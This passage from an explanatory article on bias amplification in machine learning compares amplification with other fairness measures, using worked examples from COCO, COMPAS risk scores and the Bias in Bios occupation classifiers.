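This may also be because they used the original captions as prompts. Many COCO captions state a person's gender, and Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion nearly always depicts the gender stated in the prompt. The replacements would then largely preserve the original ratio of men to women. Pictures that people generate from short prompts and post online could be more skewed. The experiment also covered only one round of replacement.

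Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, simulated up to ten rounds. In each round, they trained a new generator on data that included earlier generators' pictures, then trained image classifiers on the expanded set. To limit the set's size, they kept generated pictures from only the three most recent rounds. They also filtered out low-quality pictures.

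They thought bias would probably grow, because generators tend to produce common kinds of images and too few rare ones. The changes they observed varied, and not all were increases. Their measures compare accuracy between subgroups, such as digits of different colours, so a change in these scores doesn't show whether the classifiers exaggerated a ratio in the original data.

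## What does amplification show about fairness?

Amplification measures how far a model's predictions have moved from the associations in its training data, not whether those associations were fair. A model with no amplification can therefore still treat groups unequally.

### Comparison with other fairness measures

Several common definitions of fairness compare groups without referring to the training data. Demographic parity requires a model to give a label to the same share of each group. Equal true positive rates require the model to give the label to the same share of the people in each group to whom it applies, and equal false positive rates require the same for the people to whom it doesn't apply. Equal accuracy requires the model to be right equally often for each group.

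Wang and Russakovsky compare several such measures using an invented data set of 80 photographs, in which 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men are painting. Their model labels every man correctly but mislabels some women. The table shows one case in which the model wrongly labels five women as painting and another in which it misses five women who are painting. Each gap is the women's rate minus the men's, in percentage points.

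| Measure | No errors | 35 women labelled as painting | 25 women labelled as painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 50 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| True positive rate gap | 0 | 0 | −16.7 |
| False positive rate gap | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy gap | 0 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| A→T amplification | 0 | 6.25 | −6.25 |

The false positive rate reflects only the over-prediction, and the true positive rate reflects only the under-prediction. The accuracy gap is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

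Together, the true and false positive rates distinguish the two models. But they can't show whether an error strengthens or weakens an association in the data. If men had painted more often than women, wrongly labeling women as painters would have weakened the association but still raised women's false positive rate.

The demographic parity gap also distinguishes the two cases. In this example, A→T amplification is half the change in that gap from the data to the predictions. Demographic parity requires a gap of zero, whereas amplification is zero when the gap matches the 50 points in the data. This model could reach a gap of zero only by labelling 10 women as painting and missing at least 20 others who were.

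Zero amplification doesn't guarantee equal error rates. If the model missed five women who were painting and wrongly labeled five other women as painting, the errors would cancel out and amplification would be zero. But women would have a true positive rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 50%, compared with 100% and 0% for men.

### What the model adds to the data

The main argument for measuring amplification is that it isolates the bias a model adds. Hall and colleagues note that other fairness measures combine this with the bias the model adopted from its training data. Subtracting the bias in the data lets researchers study how choices such as network size and training time affect amplification.

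Another advantage is that a perfectly accurate model has no amplification, whereas it violates demographic parity whenever the true rates differ between groups.

### Which errors do more harm?

Wang and Russakovsky also argue that errors matching historical stereotypes can do more harm than other errors. For example, wrongly labelling women as cooking has worse connotations than wrongly labelling men as cooking. They suggest that researchers can often use patterns in the training data to identify the more harmful errors.

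Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, tested similar ideas on people. They first asked 80 participants about the 80 types of object in COCO, and between 11 and 30 people judged each type. Only 13 types were gender stereotyped according to more than half of the people who judged them. These included handbags and hair dryers for women, and ties and trucks for men. Ovens were also among the 13, as 12 of 23 people associated them with women.

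None of the participants saw a stereotype in keyboards or spoons, and only one of 26 saw one in forks. These objects were among the main examples of amplification in the 2017 study. A model can therefore exaggerate a statistical link with gender without reinforcing a stereotype that most people recognise.

In later experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see image-search results with different kinds of error. Some errors reinforced a stereotype, such as an oven wrongly detected in a photograph of a woman. Others violated a stereotype or were unrelated to one. Participants found the stereotype-reinforcing errors more harmful to experience, and this effect was stronger among women than men. But the errors caused little immediate change in participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group.

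These results don't rule out effects that build up over time. Wang, Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which gender-biased search results distorted people's estimates of how many men and women worked in an occupation.

One exception in the experiments was that men tended to find it more harmful when the system wrongly detected items such as cosmetics in photographs of men than of women. If the data associate cosmetics with women, this error weakens the association, so an amplification metric counts it as a reduction in bias. The researchers suggest that men may have seen such errors as a threat to masculinity, and question whether developers should always prioritize the errors that people find most harmful.

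The evidence suggests that stereotyped errors often feel worse than other errors, at least to the people they stereotype. But neither the sign nor the size of an amplification score reliably indicates how much harm an error does.

### When the training ratio is the wrong target

The main argument against relying on amplification is that it treats the training data as the standard. This is reasonable when the labels record a checkable fact, such as whether a photograph contains a pizza. Wang and Russakovsky give another example, detecting automated accounts on social media, where a system may be biased against names from certain regions.

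Zero amplification is much harder to defend as a standard of fairness when the labels record past decisions. Suppose a lender approved 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. A model trained on those decisions has zero amplification if it preserves the 20-point gap, even if the gap arose from discrimination. Hall and colleagues point out that zero amplification here requires the advantaged group to keep its advantage.

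They add that going further and reducing the gap can conflict with other definitions of fairness. It may mean rejecting qualified people from the advantaged group while accepting similarly qualified people from the other, so a given prediction no longer means the same thing for both groups. Changing how people collect the data and use the model may therefore matter more than adjusting its predictions.

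### COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US criminal justice, shows how amplification and other fairness measures can give conflicting results. It gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for risks such as reoffending, which judges may consider when deciding whether to grant bail. The news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of its scores in 2016.

Wang and Russakovsky varied the threshold above which a defendant counts as high risk. A→T amplification by race was close to zero at almost all thresholds. But the false positive rate, the share of people who were labelled high risk among those who did not reoffend, differed greatly by race at every realistic threshold. At the threshold ProPublica used, the rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

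An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 people in each of two groups, and police later rearrest 50 in the first and 30 in the second. A model labels 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second as high risk, so it has zero amplification. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high risk are rearrested.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
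| Rearrested | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high risk and rearrested | 30 | 18 |
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 20 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, and the model labels 60% of the rearrested people in each group high-risk. But people in the first group who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to have been wrongly labelled high-risk as those in the second.

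Wang and Russakovsky attribute the low amplification to the design of COMPAS, which its developers calibrated so that a score would mean roughly the same risk for each racial group. But calibration doesn't guarantee low amplification, because turning correct probabilities into yes-or-no answers can still exaggerate a difference, as with the photographs of cooks.

The reference rates are also uncertain. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that an error in preparing the data had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on false positive rates, but it matters more for amplification, which compares predictions directly with the rates in the data.

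Even correct records would not settle whether the tool is fair, because they measure arrests instead of crimes. Wang and Russakovsky also note that treating a person's risk as fixed overlooks that it could be reduced, for example by offering support.

### Does biased arrest data make a model more biased?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that models trained on biased arrest data increase the bias. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data that ProPublica released, then compared its predictions with the original labels.

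The disparate impact ratio compares how often two groups receive an outcome. A value of 1 means both groups receive it equally often. The ratio was 0.48 in the data and 0.37 in the predictions. In other words, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. According to a statistical test, chance was very unlikely to explain the change.

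Like the tests of amplification on imSitu and COCO, this comparison sets a model's predictions against the labels it learned from. But the article's appendix shows that these labels are risk scores COMPAS had already assigned, not arrests. Only a third of them are scores for recidivism, and the rest are for violence or failing to appear in court.

The experiment therefore shows that a model trained to imitate COMPAS exaggerated the relative racial difference in COMPAS's scores, not that COMPAS exaggerated a difference in arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that they tested common models rather than COMPAS itself, but argue that COMPAS probably increases bias at least as much.

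A change in the ratio also doesn't establish amplification on the directional metric, which uses differences between rates. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another have a high-risk label in the data, and the model predicts it for 20% and 8%. The ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which suggests more bias, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the A→T score is −0.04.

Something similar could have happened here. The average COMPAS score in the data was only 3.6, so high-risk labels were probably in the minority, and models often predict rare labels less often than they occur. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report the ratios but not the underlying rates, so readers can't calculate the directional score. The article also defines "high risk" as a score of at least 6 in the main text but at least 5 in the appendix.

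One explanation for amplification is that a model trained to predict a biased outcome, such as arrest, learns to use traits associated with race. This explains how a model can reproduce bias, but not why the bias must increase. A model whose predictions matched each group's arrest rate exactly would have zero amplification, however biased the arrests were.

The stronger part of their argument concerns the arrests. They cite estimates that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests in the US but only 12.5% of illegal drug users. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model that predicts these rates perfectly makes one group look twice as likely to reoffend as the other, although both reoffend at the same rate. Measuring amplification can't reveal this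 bias because it is already in the labels.

### Compounding imbalance

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, describe another way a classifier can worsen an inequality. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to identify each person's occupation from the text. A recruiter might use a similar system to find candidates.

If the classifier recognises women less often than men in an occupation where women are already a minority, women make up an even smaller share of the people it correctly identifies. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding imbalance. For a gender $g$ and an occupation $y$, the share is

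$$P(G=g \mid Y=\hat Y=y) = \frac{\pi_{g,y}\,\text{TPR}_{g,y}}{P(\hat Y=y \mid Y=y)}$$

Here $G$ is the person's gender, $Y$ is their true occupation and $\hat Y$ is the predicted one. $\pi_{g,y}$ is the share of people in occupation $y$ who have gender $g$. $\text{TPR}_{g,y}$ is the true positive rate, the share of people of gender $g$ in occupation $y$ whom the classifier labels correctly. The denominator is the share of everyone in the occupation whom it labels correctly.

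In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. One classifier recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, so women's share of the correctly identified surgeons was

$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116$$

or 11.6%. The pattern was not limited to surgeons. Across occupations, the smaller women's share was, the worse the classifiers tended to be at recognising women relative to men, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86.

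Removing first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" reduced the gaps, with little effect on overall accuracy. But the correlations remained between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words still indicated gender, and a separate classifier correctly predicted it for up to 68% of the edited biographies, compared with 50% by chance.

Compounding imbalance differs from bias amplification because it counts only correct predictions. Suppose 14.6% of 1,000 surgeons are women, and the classifier correctly identifies about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. If it also mislabels 24 women from other occupations as surgeons, but no men, women make up 14.6% of all predicted surgeons. The 2017 metric is then zero because the predicted ratio matches the true one, but the classifier is still more likely to miss female surgeons than male ones.

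The effect can also build up over repeated rounds. If only the people a classifier recognised stayed in the pool of surgeons, and its true positive rates didn't change, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% after one round and 4.4% after five. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the gap between the rates varied with the gender ratio, and also found that imbalances grew. These simulations illustrate a risk and don't predict actual hiring, where new people enter the pool and employers use other information.

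De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this to the idea of compounding injustice from political philosophy. On this view, people have a general duty not to harm someone through an action that is informed by an earlier injustice against that person and makes that injustice worse. Whether a classifier violates this duty depends on why the original imbalance exists, which cannot be determined from the formula or an amplification score.

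### The limits of gender labels

All these measures depend on how researchers assign people to groups, which in image collections is usually based on annotators' perceptions. Dehdashtian and colleagues cite the argument that technology workers and scientists have also had a large role in deciding which identity categories these data sets include. Most studies use only two gender categories, so they can't show whether a model exaggerates associations involving people who are neither men nor women.

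Annotators' assumptions can also hide amplification. Suppose 60 of 100 cooks are women, but annotators see six men from behind and label them as women because they are in a kitchen. Women's share in the training data becomes 66%. A model that repeats these mistakes has zero amplification, although it overstates women's true share by six points. The COCO captions of snowboarders suggest this is a realistic concern.

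The biographies have only part of this problem. People usually write their own biographies in the third person, so the pronouns probably reflect how they identify. But De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't confirm who wrote each one, and they acknowledge that their two gender categories exclude people who don't fit either.
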